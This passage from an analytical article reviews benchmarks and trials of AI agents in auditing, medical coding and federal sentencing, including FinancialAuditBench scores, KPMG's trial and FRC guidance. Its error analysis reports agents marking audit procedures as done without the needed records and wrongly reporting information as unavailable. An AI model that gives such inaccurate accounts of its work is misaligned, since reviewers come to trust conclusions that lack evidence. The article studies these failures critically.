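AuditFlow comes closest to testing domain strategy in its comparison of the compliance and forensic agents, whose scores differed by almost 19 points. Both agents used the same model and checkers but worked in a different order. The forensic agent also had nine extra tools, which could have distracted it. When the researchers gave those tools to the compliance agent in the full system, running on GPT-6.1 Sol, it used them for only four of its 2,384 calls, and the system's accuracy hardly changed. The order of work is therefore a plausible cause of the gap, but the two agents' instructions also differed in other ways.

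General coding agents provide a cleaner test of the environment. The researchers tested four of them on 100 cases they had selected as difficult. They gave the agents the filing, the question and a description of the three rules, and let them write their own code. They then repeated the test on the same cases, this time giving the agents access to AuditFlow's environment.

| Coding agent | Own code only (%) | With AuditFlow's environment (%) |
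|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5.5 | 83 | 91 |
| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 85 | 93 |
| OpenClaw, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 79 | 90 |
| DeepSeek's harness, DeepSeek Flash | 76 | 88 |

The environment helped every agent, but the agents already did well without it. A strong agent that can write code can turn a written rule into a checker by itself. No agent solved any of the seven breakdown cases, with or without the environment. The filings in these cases are huge, with a median of 72 breakdown figures for the number being checked, and it can be unclear which of them should add up to the total.

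### When a negative number is legitimate

The program's score of 86.7% depends on which concepts the sign rule exempts. AuditFlow's first sign checker exempted most concepts on the credit side of the books, which include debts, equity and revenue, because some of them can properly be negative. For example, a company's accumulated profits turn negative after enough losses. With this cautious checker, the program scored only 58.8% and missed 274 violations, 258 of which involved credit-side concepts.

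The researchers then removed the exemption, which raised the score to 86.7%. The broader checker may also flag legitimate negative numbers, but the test could not detect this because every case was a real violation. AuditAgent's evaluation has the same weakness, as it also included no honest companies.

In another test, the agents could also report violations that the checker had missed. With the cautious checker, this raised Sonnet's score from 69.7% to 84.3% and GPT-4o's from 62.7% to 73.7%, but lowered Qwen3.6-27B's from 68.3% to 59.7%. With the broader checker, Sonnet's score rose by two points and GPT-4o's did not change. An agent's judgment can therefore make up for an incomplete rule, although this depends on the model. The gains may also partly reflect a tendency to report errors, which carries no penalty on a test without correct filings.

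### AuditFraudBench and misleading explanations

*AuditFraudBench* covers questions that no checker can settle. Its cases come from 84 enforcement releases, in which the US Securities and Exchange Commission describes accounting misconduct that it has punished. The researchers combined these with the companies' original reports and, where available, the corrected versions. They asked models three things:

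- whether the managers' explanation accounts for the difference between the original and corrected figures (34 cases)
- whether a passage from the original report is misleading (294 cases)
- which of five types of manipulation a description of the misconduct fits (295 cases)

The table gives accuracy as a percentage. The last row shows what a program would score by always giving the most common answer.

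| Model | Explanation | Misleading passage | Type of manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 4.1 | 52.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 97.1 | 5.8 | 49.5 |
| Qwen 32B, with reasoning | 97.1 | 24.5 | 50.5 |
| Same answer every time | 100 | 100 | 37.3 |

The first two tasks measure very little, because every explanation in the data is wrong and every passage is misleading.

The models' written explanations are more informative. The company MQ Associates reported a profit of $1.2 million for 2002 and later corrected it to a loss of $3.7 million. The managers' text discussed how the number of the company's centres grew from 1997 to 2000. GPT-5.5 rejected this as an explanation because it covered the wrong years. It did not identify the real cause, which was that the company had set aside too little for bills that customers would not pay in full. It could not have done so, because the prompt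 contained only the profit figures and the managers' text.

The passage task has the same problem. In one passage, the newspaper publisher Tribune attributes a 2% rise in revenue in 2002 to improvements in publishing, broadcasting and other businesses. The passage omits that two of Tribune's newspapers had inflated their circulation figures. DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the passage not misleading, which is a reasonable answer based on that text alone.

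The researchers call this pattern in GPT-5.5 "omission blindness" because the model checks for false statements but not for missing facts. That may be a real weakness. GPT-5.5 also treated MQ's admission that it had grown more slowly than the market as a sign of honesty. But the test cannot distinguish a model that fails to look for missing facts from one that has nowhere to look for them. A better test would include passages from honest companies and let the model search the rest of the filing.

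Models also gave the right answer for the wrong reason. A passage from Premier Financial Bancorp gives total assets of $62 million but loans of $332 million, which is impossible because loans are assets. Both GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash called the passage misleading for that reason. The actual fraud involved fictitious loans and concealed losses, which the models would have missed if the figures had added up.

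The third task is the fairest because it has a mix of correct answers. GPT-5.5 did better than always choosing the most common type, but it was still wrong almost half the time. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash both classified the Tribune case as false timing of revenue, whose definition includes "fictitious sales", a phrase also used in the case description. The official answer is a distorted narrative, because circulation is not revenue. But according to the official answer to the passage task, the inflated circulation overstated Tribune's revenue, and on that reading the models' classification is defensible.

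### Computable rules and judgment

Developers can build a rule into a tool if they can list its inputs in advance and write down what to do with them. To check total assets, a program needs only the reported numbers and their weights, which it uses to compute a sum. Every model that calls the program on the same number gets the same result. The software then contains the audit knowledge, and the model only has to call it at the right time.

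No such list exists for judging whether Tribune's explanation was plausible. An auditor would have to think of what else should be true if the newspapers were really doing better, such as distributors paying for more copies and returning fewer unsold ones. The auditor would then need records from outside the filing, and would have to consider innocent reasons for any mismatch. A tool could compare copies sold with cash received, but someone has to think of that comparison and interpret the result.

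Computable checks also cannot replace this judgment, because a careful fraud passes them. The invented invoice INV-9902 adds $4,500 to both revenue and receivables, so every total in the filing still equals the sum of its parts.

A single rule can require both computation and judgment. A program can check whether a number is negative, but whether it should be negative depends on what the number means and, for some concepts, on what happened at the company. Audit workpapers also involve both. An agent could perfectly match the quantities on an invoice and a bill of lading, which is computable, and still produce a workpaper that an auditor would reject, because accepting a client's own report as evidence takes judgment.

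## Audit fieldwork by the models of 2026

*FinancialAuditBench* tests calculation and judgment together. Huang and colleagues published it in September 2026 with results for eleven models. Each model made eight attempts at 45 workpapers in the plain command-line loop. In another 45 tasks, the agent had to review and correct a workpaper from one of those attempts.

### What the agent receives

Fieldwork is the stage of an audit in which staff collect evidence and test the books. By then, more senior auditors have assessed the risks and chosen the procedures. The benchmark keeps this division of labour. An agent finds four folders:

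- Planning documents, which include the risk assessment, the plan for selecting items to test, a register of procedures, and a memo on how large an error has to be to matter.
- Records from the client, such as ledgers, invoices, shipping records and a list of what each customer owes.
- Documents that reached the auditor directly from banks, lenders and customers.
- Blank workpapers with the procedures already written in.

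The task supplies most of the domain strategy, and the folders separate the client's own records from outside evidence. The agent still has to find the right document, choose between documents that cover the same fact, do the calculations and write a conclusion. AuditAgent found at most 29% of the known issues, but it had a much more open task, used older models and measured performance differently, so the two results can't be compared directly.

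Real audit files are confidential, so Huang and colleagues generated the six companies with a program that links about 250 quantities through about 1,000 dependencies. A company's industry, either manufacturing or staffing services, determines the ranges from which the program draws its revenue and the share of revenue spent on payroll. If the program draws revenue of $40 million and a payroll share of 30%, payroll is $12 million, and every document that mentions payroll has to fit that figure.

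Some of the ranges come from real audits. Auditors could not always judge from experience whether a detail was realistic, such as the proportion of raw material that a mid-sized factory wastes. The researchers therefore extracted statistics from past audit files and added random noise to protect the clients. The protection has a formal definition, called differential privacy. Let D and D′ be two collections of files that differ by one audit, and let M be the noisy procedure. For every set S of possible results,

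Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The benchmark's values of ε ≈ 3.65 and δ = 0.00001 give a fairly loose worst-case limit. Adding or removing one client's audit can make a given result at most about 38 times as likely, apart from an additional probability of up to δ.

At least one licensed auditor completed or reviewed each reference workpaper. A senior auditor wrote example rubrics, an AI model extended their structure to the other tasks, and licensed auditors revised the results after comparing them with agents' work. A program finds and checks the relevant cells. When a table has several valid layouts, a language model, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades it.

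### Scores and costs

Partial credit is the share of checks that a workpaper meets. The counts in the fourth and fifth columns follow from the published percentages.

| Model | Strict pass (%) | Partial credit (%) | Tasks passed on all 8 attempts (of 45) | Tasks never passed (of 45) | Cost per attempt | Minutes per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.17 | 95.84 | 20 | 6 | $3.30 | 11 |
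| Claude Fable 5.1 | 65.83 | 94.81 | 14 | 8 | $6.49 | 13 |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.22 | 91.12 | 8 | 16 | $1.62 | 12 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.17 | 89.41 | 8 | 16 | $0.91 | 4 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.61 | 90.95 | 6 | 11 | $2.96 | 8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40.28 | 88.66 | 3 | 16 | $0.40 | 2 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 39.44 | 89.62 | 6 | 15 | $1.87 | 7 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 33.06 | 88.31 | 1 | 18 | $0.14 | 16 |
| GLM-5.2 | 29.44 | 87.56 | 7 | 19 | $0.63 | 12 |
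| Kimi K3 | 28.89 | 86.01 | 0 | 19 | $0.63 | 9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.50 | 87.88 | 8 | 25 | $1.80 | 19 |

The gap between the two Claude models could be due to chance, but both are well ahead of the rest. Their lead depends on reasoning effort, which was set to medium for every model in this comparison except GLM-5.2. GPT-6 Astra passed 55.00% of the time at high effort and 71.11% at maximum effort, slightly more than Opus 5.5 at medium. At maximum effort, each attempt took 25 minutes and cost $8.27. Huang and colleagues varied the effort only for GPT-6 Astra, so how much the other models would gain is unknown. No scores for newer models appear to be public yet.

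These scores also have no human baseline, because too few auditors completed the workpapers independently for the researchers to estimate human accuracy. A junior auditor's first draft would presumably fail some of the checks too, which is why audit firms have senior staff review it.

### From ten checks to a whole workpaper

A partial-credit score of 95.84% sounds nearly finished, while a strict pass rate of 69.17% sounds unreliable. But the second figure is roughly what the first one implies. Suppose a workpaper has ten checks and the agent passes each independently with probability 0.9584. It then passes all ten with probability

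0.9584^10 ≈ 0.65.

The same calculation predicts 27% for Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 27.50%, and 39% for GPT-6 Astra, which scored 43.61%. It is less accurate for GPT-5.6 Sol, predicting 33% against an actual 44.17%. Checks in the same workpaper aren't really independent, and rubrics differ in length, so a closer match would be partly luck.

Small improvements on individual checks can therefore raise the strict pass rate a lot. To pass all ten checks 95% of the time, an agent would need to pass each one about 99.5% of the time, which is roughly an eighth of Opus's error rate. Ten checks also cover only a sample of a workpaper, and with 50 independent checks at 95.84% each, the strict pass rate would be 12%. Huang and colleagues also warn that a passing workpaper may contain errors that the rubric doesn't cover and that more detailed rubrics might reveal them.

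### Failures that repeat

If Opus 5.5 had a 69.17% chance on every task, it would pass a given task eight times in a row with probability

0.6917^8 ≈ 0.05.

If all 45 tasks were equally hard, the model's overall pass rate would imply passing two or three of them on all eight attempts. It passed 20, which is the reported pass^8 of 44.44%. It also failed six tasks on all eight attempts, which would almost never happen if the tasks were equally hard. On the other 19 tasks, it passed 89 of 152 attempts, or 59%.

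The failures cluster in particular tasks. The agent may keep choosing the same wrong document, or the task may need a step that the agent rarely takes. A mistake in the rubric would produce the same pattern, since it would fail every attempt, although auditors checked the rubrics for fairness.

An audit firm can't fix such failures by running the agent again. If all eight attempts contain the same mistake, their agreement could make a reviewer more confident in it. Repeated runs are more useful on the 19 mixed tasks, where a reviewer can check the points on which attempts differ. Opus passed 39 of the 45 tasks at least once, but a firm could get that result only if someone could recognise a successful attempt without an answer key.

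Two models with similar average pass rates can also differ widely in consistency. Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 both passed on between 27% and 29% of attempts. Gemini passed eight tasks every time and failed 25 every time, while Kimi passed 26 tasks at least once but none every time. A firm that knew which eight tasks Gemini always passed could give it those and keep the rest, but it could not safely hand any task to Kimi.

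### The workpapers that take auditors longest

The type of workpaper explains much of the clustering. The table gives the average strict pass rate for all eleven models and the auditors' estimates of how long each workpaper takes by hand.

| Workpaper | Average strict pass (%) | Auditor's time (hours) | Median agent time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Journal-entry completeness | 94.51 | 2–4 | 7 |
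| Accounts payable | 68.18 | 4–6 | 9 |
| Cash | 56.06 | 3–5 | 8 |
| Fixed assets | 54.17 | 2–4 | 8 |
| Debt | 52.08 | 3–5 | 8 |
| Journal-entry risk testing | 16.86 | 6–10 | 12 |
| Revenue | 7.58 | 8–12 | 10 |
| Accounts receivable | 4.17 | 6–10 | 12 |

Agents passed workpapers testing the completeness of journal entries almost every time, but passed those testing the entries for fraud risk only about one time in six. The completeness test is a computation. A short program can add up the entries for each account and check whether they explain the change in its balance over the year. Risk testing requires judgment, because the auditor has to pick out entries that might conceal fraud and find out whether there is a good reason for them.

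The three workpapers with the lowest pass rates are also the three that take auditors longest. They plausibly present more opportunities for error, and perhaps have longer rubrics. The agents may also have stopped too early, since they spent only a few minutes more on these workpapers than on the others, while auditors allow roughly twice as long. The gains from higher reasoning effort are consistent with that explanation, since GPT-6 Astra took three times as long at maximum effort as at medium and passed far more often. Breaking those gains down by type of workpaper would test the explanation, but Huang and colleagues don't do this.

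Agents passed fewer receivables tasks than their partial credit would suggest. They met about 83% of the checks on average, which would give a strict pass rate of 15% if each task had ten independent checks, but the actual rate was 4%. Either the receivables rubrics are longer than average or they contain some check that almost every agent fails. For revenue, agents met 78% of the checks on average, and the same calculation gives 8%, which matches the actual strict pass rate.

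Revenue and receivables carry the greatest presumed risk of fraud, and auditing them requires weighing the client's paperwork against outside evidence. An agent that is reliable only on the rest of the file would leave the riskiest part of the audit to people.

### Four recurring errors

Auditors compared the agents' workpapers with the reference versions and repeated some of the procedures. They found four recurring kinds of error. They didn't count the errors, and one error can belong to more than one kind.

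| Error | Example | Part of domain strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring knock-on effects | The agent adds figures to a table without noticing that the column total now includes amounts that don't belong in it | Order: what to check next |
| Stopping at the obvious document | The agent reads a schedule of shipments near the year-end and reports that the details are unavailable, although the full shipping log has them | Where to look |
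| Accepting the client's document | The agent vouches receivables to a cash receipts report that the client prepared instead of a bank statement | What counts as evidence |
| Filling in items that should stay open | The agent has no records from after the year-end, so it performs a test of that period on the current year's transactions | When to stop |

The column-total error is only partly an auditing error, since anyone who edits a spreadsheet should check what depends on the cell they changed. It is also the easiest of the four to prevent with software, because a program can recalculate each total and report any that changed unexpectedly.

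Stopping at the obvious document is more serious in an audit than elsewhere because "could not verify" is a legitimate result, and a reviewer may accept it without suspecting that the agent barely looked. The agent stops there because it fails to consider that a summary schedule usually has a fuller record behind it. It has the tools to look further, since an agent with a command line can search every file in the folder for a customer's name. The limit of 200 calls doesn't explain the failure if the agent itself decides to end the search.

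Choosing a client's report over a bank's comes closest to a pure failure of domain strategy, because the folder names showed which documents came from the client. This error supports the claim that training doesn't reliably teach the strategy, but without a count, how often these models make it is unknown.

Agents filled in the review of subsequent events without the right records. In this test, auditors look at what happened after the year-end because it can change how they see the accounts. If a large customer went bankrupt in January, for example, the money it owed in December may have been worth little. Transactions from the year itself wouldn't show the bankruptcy. The agents should have written that they couldn't perform the procedure as designed.

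The agent may have made this mistake partly because it can't contact anyone and its instructions tell it to complete the workpaper. A human auditor would ask the client for the missing records. To be fair to the agents, Huang and colleagues wrote rubrics that leave out the parts of a workpaper affected by missing information. The published scores probably understate the problem as a result, because those are the parts where an agent would have to leave something unresolved.

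A general instruction can't easily fix both of the last two stopping errors. In the shipping case, the agent said information was missing when it wasn't, and in the subsequent-events case it carried on even though information was missing. Telling the agent to admit uncertainty more readily would help with the second error but could make the first worse. An auditor avoids both by knowing which records a company should have and where it keeps them.

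These results don't measure how much domain strategy helps, because Huang and colleagues didn't run the agents without the audit plan or with extra guidance on evidence. The gains from higher reasoning effort are indirect evidence that difficulty applying the strategy was at least as much of a problem as lacking it.

### Agents as reviewers

In the review tasks, every model started from the same 45 workpapers, each completed by a randomly chosen model. Thirteen of them (28.89%) passed before the review, and 28 (62.22%) passed after Opus 5.5 reviewed them. All ten models tested improved the workpapers overall, but GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Kimi K3 each raised the number passing only from 13 to 15. Some workpapers scored lower after the review.

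Reviewing a draft gave about the same result as starting from a blank template:

| Model | Completing a workpaper (% passed) | After reviewing another draft (% passed) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 69.17 | 62.22 |
| Grok 4.6 | 47.22 | 46.67 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 43.61 | 33.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 40.28 | 42.22 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 27.50 | 33.33 |

Each model reviewed each workpaper only once, so differences of a few points mean little. Still, the final quality seems to depend mainly on the reviewing model. A likely reason is that an agent misses the same things in another agent's workpaper as it would in its own. If so, a second agent adds little unless it is better than the first or has different weaknesses. The obvious next experiment is to have Opus review its own drafts and see whether it does better on the six tasks it never passed.

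### What the speed is worth

The auditors estimated that these workpapers take two to twelve hours each by hand, while the agents took a median of seven to twelve minutes. A revenue workpaper takes a person about 50 to 70 times as long as it takes an agent. The estimates exclude the time that senior staff spend on review and corrections, so they don't show how much an audit firm would save.

The saving depends on the review. If Opus completes 100 workpapers like these, about 31 will contain at least one error that the rubric would catch, and the reviewer won't know which ones. The agents' writing made review harder. They described at length how they had reached an answer but were less clear about what the evidence showed. They also wrote in sentence fragments and formatted the cells badly. These faults matter in a workpaper, but the rubrics hardly measure them.

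Many audit firms also use software that an agent can't operate from a command line. In a test of this limitation, ChatGPT completed one company's eight workpapers mainly with a mouse and keyboard. It passed four (50.00%) and earned partial credit of 92.84%. With the command line, the same model, GPT-6 Astra, averaged a pass rate of 54.69% and partial credit of 93.58% on those tasks. The main drawback of using the mouse and keyboard was speed, since the eight workpapers took 283 minutes instead of 65. Eight tasks are too few to detect a modest difference in accuracy, but the change in tools clearly didn't cause a large one.

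### Who made the benchmark

Most of the people who wrote *FinancialAuditBench* work or worked at Modus, which sells AI software for audits. Modus supported the research, and its chief executive, Arush Jain, co-wrote the paper. In April 2026 Modus announced that it had raised $85 million. According to Bramwell's *Modus Raises $85 Million in Funding for AI-Native Accounting Technology*, part of the money will go into the company's AI platform and part into accounting firms. Modus buys majority stakes in advisory businesses affiliated with those firms (Axios, 2026).

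The paper concludes that agents save auditors time but still need auditors, and a company in that position gains if people believe this. That doesn't make the conclusion wrong, and a sceptic can rerun the test because the tasks, rubrics and grading code are public. The published version of the program that generates the companies is less useful for checking the result because it omits much of the accounting logic.

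Huang and colleagues also list limits unrelated to Modus. The benchmark covers two industries and a few types of workpaper, and its invented companies may be simpler than real clients. They deliberately minimised errors and ambiguities in the files, though some remain. Real clients send incomplete or disorganised records, and an auditor spends weeks going back to them with questions. An agent that scores 69% on tidy files might do worse on such records, or might do better if it could ask the client questions.

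### KPMG's trial on a listed company

In a trial called Project Exponential, KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, ran more than 100 agents on the accounts of an unnamed client in the FTSE 250, an index of mid-sized companies listed in London. *KPMG trials AI agents to audit UK-listed FTSE 250 company* (Umesh, 2026) reports that the agents worked in every phase of the audit. They gathered and analysed data, documented their work, proposed next steps and drafted findings. According to the Daily Pioneer's *KPMG runs first end-to-end AI audit of UK-listed firm*, a conventional audit ran alongside, and KPMG didn't use the agents' work to sign off the accounts.

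Cath Burnet, KPMG's head of audit in the UK, said that the results agreed with the normal audit "in most cases". In some areas the agents went deeper than the firm's accountants and asked "better questions". Burnet also said that the firm could now test every transaction in a data set instead of taking a sample (Ingham, 2026, *KPMG says AI auditors nearly as good as humans*).

Testing every invoice has an advantage over sampling. Suppose 1% of a company's 200,000 invoices are wrong. An auditor who checks 60 at random has a 45% chance of finding at least one of the bad ones (1 − 0.99^60 ≈ 0.45), while a system that checks them all will come across all 2,000. But someone has to investigate the false alarms, and if the system wrongly flags one correct invoice in 200, there will be 990 of them. Checking every invoice also won't expose a carefully forged sale if the system compares the client's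 invoices only with the client's own shipping records.

People had a large part in the trial. Two partners, a director, senior managers and junior accountants spent four months building the system, and then ran it. Staff set the agents' objectives, supplied information about the company and its previous audits, and checked the work throughout. They also signed off on the results, according to *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* (Kobie, 2026). An auditor once had to step in because an agent had failed to match regulations with the company's documents. Public reports on the trial don't specify which regulations these were or how the auditor noticed.

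The trial is therefore weak evidence about general-purpose agents. Experienced auditors told its agents what to do, and the previous year's audit would have shown them where the difficult areas were. It is better evidence that a firm can build its domain strategy into a system of agents and get useful work from it.

The quality of that work is hard to judge. KPMG doesn't appear to have published an error rate, and the press reports don't give one. They also omit the number of misstatements each team found, the number of false alarms, and the hours staff spent checking. Agreement with the human audit is weak evidence by itself, because if a company's accounts are sound, an agent that tests them badly and finds nothing will reach the same conclusion as a careful auditor. A better test would be to plant known errors in a copy of the books and count how many each team found. KPMG also has an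 interest in presenting its technology as advanced and its auditors as indispensable, and Burnet argued for both.

KPMG plans to extend the trial to as many as 20 larger audits. Burnet said that few companies have data clean enough for AI on a large scale, and that the technology can't yet handle thousands of audits. PwC has also run AI audits alongside human ones, according to the Daily Pioneer.

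In April 2026 KPMG said it would test agents that choose which other agents to use and start the next steps, according to Bloomberg Law's *KPMG to Test Advanced AI Agents in Next Phase for Audits* (2026). The order of work would then depend more on the model. The tests would begin with physical assets and revenue. Revenue is a demanding place to start, because the agents in *FinancialAuditBench* passed fewer than one in ten revenue workpapers.

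### The regulator's guidance

The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates auditors in the UK, published guidance on generative and agentic AI on 30 March 2026. Its announcement, *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), describes this as the first such guidance from any audit regulator. *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026) covers the risks to audit quality and ways of reducing them, and works through two example uses. The FRC accepts that agents can carry out whole audit procedures, or parts of them, with appropriate human oversight.

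The FRC's *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* (2026) groups the precautions into four kinds: system design, certification, staff education and governance, and human review. Firms use professional judgment to decide how much of each to do, but together the precautions should justify "appropriate confidence" in the output. They would catch different errors. A firm could design its system to reject a client's report where the procedure calls for a bank statement. Before approving the system, the firm could run it many times on workpapers with known answers to find the tasks it always fails. Neither step would help much with a problem peculiar to one client, so the firm would have to rely on human review to catch it.

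An earlier paper, the FRC's *AI in audit* (2025), shows how a tool can mislead the people using it. In its invented example, an audit firm uses statistical software, not a language-model agent, to find unusual journal entries, which may conceal fraud. If a company always posts a certain transaction to the wrong account, the software misses the error because it looks normal. The firm therefore also runs fixed rules that flag combinations of accounts its experts consider suspicious.

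Later in the example, the software flags some entries because their values are unusual for their description and time of posting. The audit team finds that the values are correct. It then looks at similar entries that the software had treated as normal and discovers that those have the wrong descriptions. The transactions are genuine, but the team would have missed the mistake if it had only cleared the flagged entries. It found the mistake because the firm's method required it to ask why the software had flagged the entries.

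The 2025 paper also suggests that a firm may need to document less about a research tool if auditors check all its output against the sources it cites. This check would expose an agent that had relied on a client's cash receipts report, but not one that had never opened the shipping log, because the citations lead a reviewer only to documents the agent used. Someone also has to check whether the agent left out any relevant documents.

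Audit firms and their "Responsible Individuals", the qualified auditors who sign audit reports on a firm's behalf, remain accountable for audit quality, according to a statement from the regulator quoted in PQ Magazine's *New innovative FRC guidance on audit and AI*. Mark Babington, the FRC's executive director of regulatory standards, told the *Financial Times* in November that auditors must be able to explain and verify the machines' results. KPMG's system keeps a detailed log with the time of every interaction, which should help auditors explain them. A log can show that an agent relied on a certain report, but an auditor still has to decide whether that report was good enough.

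The regulator also worries about auditor independence. An agent that reads all of a company's transactions may find information the company's managers would pay for, such as which suppliers overcharge. If the audit firm used those findings to advise the company, it could end up auditing the results of its own advice.

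## Medical coding, criminal sentencing and quality control by fixed procedure

Auditing standards leave many choices to the auditor. Medical coders, federal judges and industrial quality engineers work from procedures that spell out much more of the job, so researchers can use these fields to test whether an agent can follow a written strategy. *Tasks over Application Manuals* (Soni, Murtaza and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the official manuals for medical coding and federal sentencing. *DMAIC-Bench* (Peng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents doing quality-control analysis refrain from taking the next step when their own results rule it out.

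### From a diagnosis to a code

After a patient leaves an American hospital, a coder converts the discharge summary into ICD-10-CM codes, which the hospital needs for billing. There are more than 70,000 codes, and *Code Like Humans* (2025) explains that coders use three official documents to find the right ones. The Alphabetic Index leads from a medical term to possible codes. The Tabular List arranges the codes in a hierarchy, so the coder can check whether a more specific one exists. The guidelines cover which conditions to report, in what order, and when one code requires another. In the 2019 edition, which the benchmark uses, the index has 1,304 pages, the list 1,942 and the guidelines 120.

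One patient in the benchmark arrived with abdominal pain and constipation brought on by opioids, and had prostate cancer that had spread to the bones. The coder looks up constipation in the Index, finds a family of codes and checks the candidates in the Tabular List. The benchmark's answer is K59.00. Because opioids caused the constipation, the manual also requires a code for the drug's adverse effect, T40.2X5A. The coder then repeats the lookup for the prostate cancer (C61), the bone metastasis (C79.51) and every other condition that mattered during the stay. Long-term insulin use also gets a code, though it isn't a diagnosis. The full answer has 17 codes.

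### From an offence to a sentencing range

Federal judges start from the Sentencing Guidelines. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Sentencing Process*, the judge works out an offence level from 1 to 43 and a criminal history category from I to VI, then finds the cell where they meet in a table of prison terms.

In one of the benchmark's cases, the offences are conspiracy to commit bank fraud, a marijuana conspiracy and aggravated identity theft. The manual gives each of the two conspiracies a base level and adds to it:

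| | Bank fraud | Marijuana |
|---|---|---|
| Base level | 7 | 24 |
| Size of the loss | +16 | |
| Number of victims | +2 | |
| Sophisticated methods | +2 | |
| Premises kept for drugs | | +2 |
| Defendant's role | +3 | +3 |
| Subtotal | 30 | 29 |

The two subtotals are close, so each conspiracy counts as one "unit", and two units add 2 levels to the higher subtotal, making 32. Accepting responsibility takes off 3 levels, which leaves 29. For a defendant with little or no criminal record, that means 87 to 108 months in prison. The identity theft is not included in this calculation and carries its own sentence, which the defendant serves afterwards.

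People also find these steps hard. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Multiple Counts* (2026) says the rules for combining offences are confusing and sometimes led to mistakes. The commission approved a simpler version in April 2026, but the benchmark's cases use the manuals of 2021 to 2025.

### Browsing the manuals with tools

Soni and colleagues tested 1,000 discharge summaries and 200 sentencing cases. Their ReAct agent for medical coding had eight tools: two for the Index, four for the Tabular List and two for the guidelines. The sentencing agent had seven: three for the criminal statutes, one for finding which guideline applies to a statute, and three for the guidelines manual. Each tool showed only a list of headings or a single entry, so the agent had to decide what to open next and when to stop. Its instructions did outline the procedure. For example, the coding agent had to confirm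 every code in the Tabular List and finish by checking for missed conditions.

The researchers compared the ReAct agent with three other methods. Single-pass retrieval fetched passages from the manuals once and then answered, while agentic retrieval could search repeatedly. The staged harness gave the ReAct agent's tools to a series of workers, each responsible for one step. Every method ran on GPT-5, so the results can't separate the ReAct method's weaknesses from the model's.

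| Method | Coding: exact match (%) | Coding: precision (%) | Coding: recall (%) | Coding: main diagnosis right (%) | Sentencing: exact level (%) | Sentencing: average error (levels) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-pass retrieval | 1 | 52 | 33 | 42.7 | 7.5 | 2.87 |
| Agentic retrieval | 1 | 59 | 37 | 45.7 | 11 | 2.80 |
| ReAct | 1 | 58.9 | 26.8 | 20 | 15.5 | 3.04 |
| Staged harness | 0.7 | 59.9 | 27.4 | 50.1 | 14.5 | 2.34 |

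Exact match, like the strict pass rate for workpapers, is a very harsh measure for coding, because the average patient has almost 13 codes and a single error makes the whole list count as wrong.

Recall and precision together imply that the ReAct agent submitted about six codes per patient, of which three or four were right. Agentic retrieval submitted about eight. The ReAct agent had to open each code's entry before using it, which may have led it to stop sooner. ReAct and the staged harness found about the same share of the correct codes, so ReAct's low score on the main diagnosis may be partly due to the order in which it listed them.

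In sentencing, the ReAct agent found the exact offence level twice as often as single-pass retrieval, but it had the largest average error. A three-level error matters because, in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing Table* (2025), moving from level 10 to level 13 raises the range for someone with little or no record from 6–12 months to 12–18 months. For severe offences, the same shift can add more than five years. The staged harness might also have found the most exact levels, but the model provider's content filter ended 35 of its 200 runs without an answer. The harness got 29 of the other 165 right, or 17.6%.

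Both answer keys are imperfect records of what the manual requires. The sentencing key takes its offence levels from the lawyers' memoranda, using the prosecution's where available. Reviewers checked that the case documents supported each level, but a court might have found a different one. The medical key comes from hospital coders, who sometimes disagree. Soni and colleagues reasonably argue that such noise can't explain a recall of 37% or less.

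### Where the chain breaks

Soni and colleagues read 50 of the ReAct agent's failed runs and classified each by its first visible mistake.

| First visible mistake | Coding (25 runs) | Sentencing (25 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Took a wrong branch or lost consistency between steps | 22 | 16 |
| Stopped before finishing the procedure | 3 | 4 |
| Missed a required element, such as a reduction | 0 | 5 |

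In coding, the agent typically chose the wrong search term or family of codes early on, then worked carefully within it. In sentencing, it either started from the wrong guideline or combined the offences without checking the overall result. The table lists only three coding runs as unfinished, which seems low for an agent that submitted half as many codes as the hospital did. This is probably because the table counts only the first mistake in each run, so the unfinished total leaves out runs that chose the wrong term or family and then also stopped early.

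In *Understanding the Limits of Agentic ICD Coding*, Yock, Cao and colleagues (2026) also traced errors through the later steps. They tested six newer models with nine tools and looked closely at injury codes, which need companion codes for how and where the injury happened. Depending on the type of code, 66% to 86% of the codes the agents missed had never appeared in their search results. Once an agent had found the right code, it rarely got the details wrong.

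The agents' instructions described the companion codes as mandatory, and one tool existed specifically for finding them. So the agents often skipped a lookup that their own instructions required. The researchers then removed that instruction and kept the model and tools the same, which is a direct test of claim (c). They measured the effect with F1, which combines precision P and recall R:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

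With the written instruction, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6 both had a low F1 of 0.32 on common injury-related codes. Without it, GPT-5.2's score fell to 0.09 while Claude Opus 4.6's stayed the same, although the samples were small.

A fixed workflow wasn't a general solution. With Claude Opus 4.6, a system that always followed the same four stages scored 0.56 on rare codes overall, compared with 0.35 for an agent that chose its own steps. On the injury codes, the workflow scored below 0.03, while the agent scored between 0.28 and 0.36. The workflow couldn't easily go back to the index when one code turned out to require another.

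These studies also show that a defensible code can count as an error. In one of Yock and colleagues' cases, the agent correctly coded colitis and appendicitis. It also coded the patient's sleep apnoea, which the hospital's coders had left out, because it read the rules for hospital stays as covering chronic conditions.

### Fifteen quality-control projects

DMAIC is named after the five phases of a quality project in the Lean Six Sigma method. Engineers define a problem, measure how bad it is, analyse its causes, improve the process, and then control the process by monitoring it to keep the improvement. The later phases depend on earlier results. For example, an engineer has to show that a gauge gives consistent readings before interpreting them, and that a process is stable before calculating whether it can meet the customer's limits.

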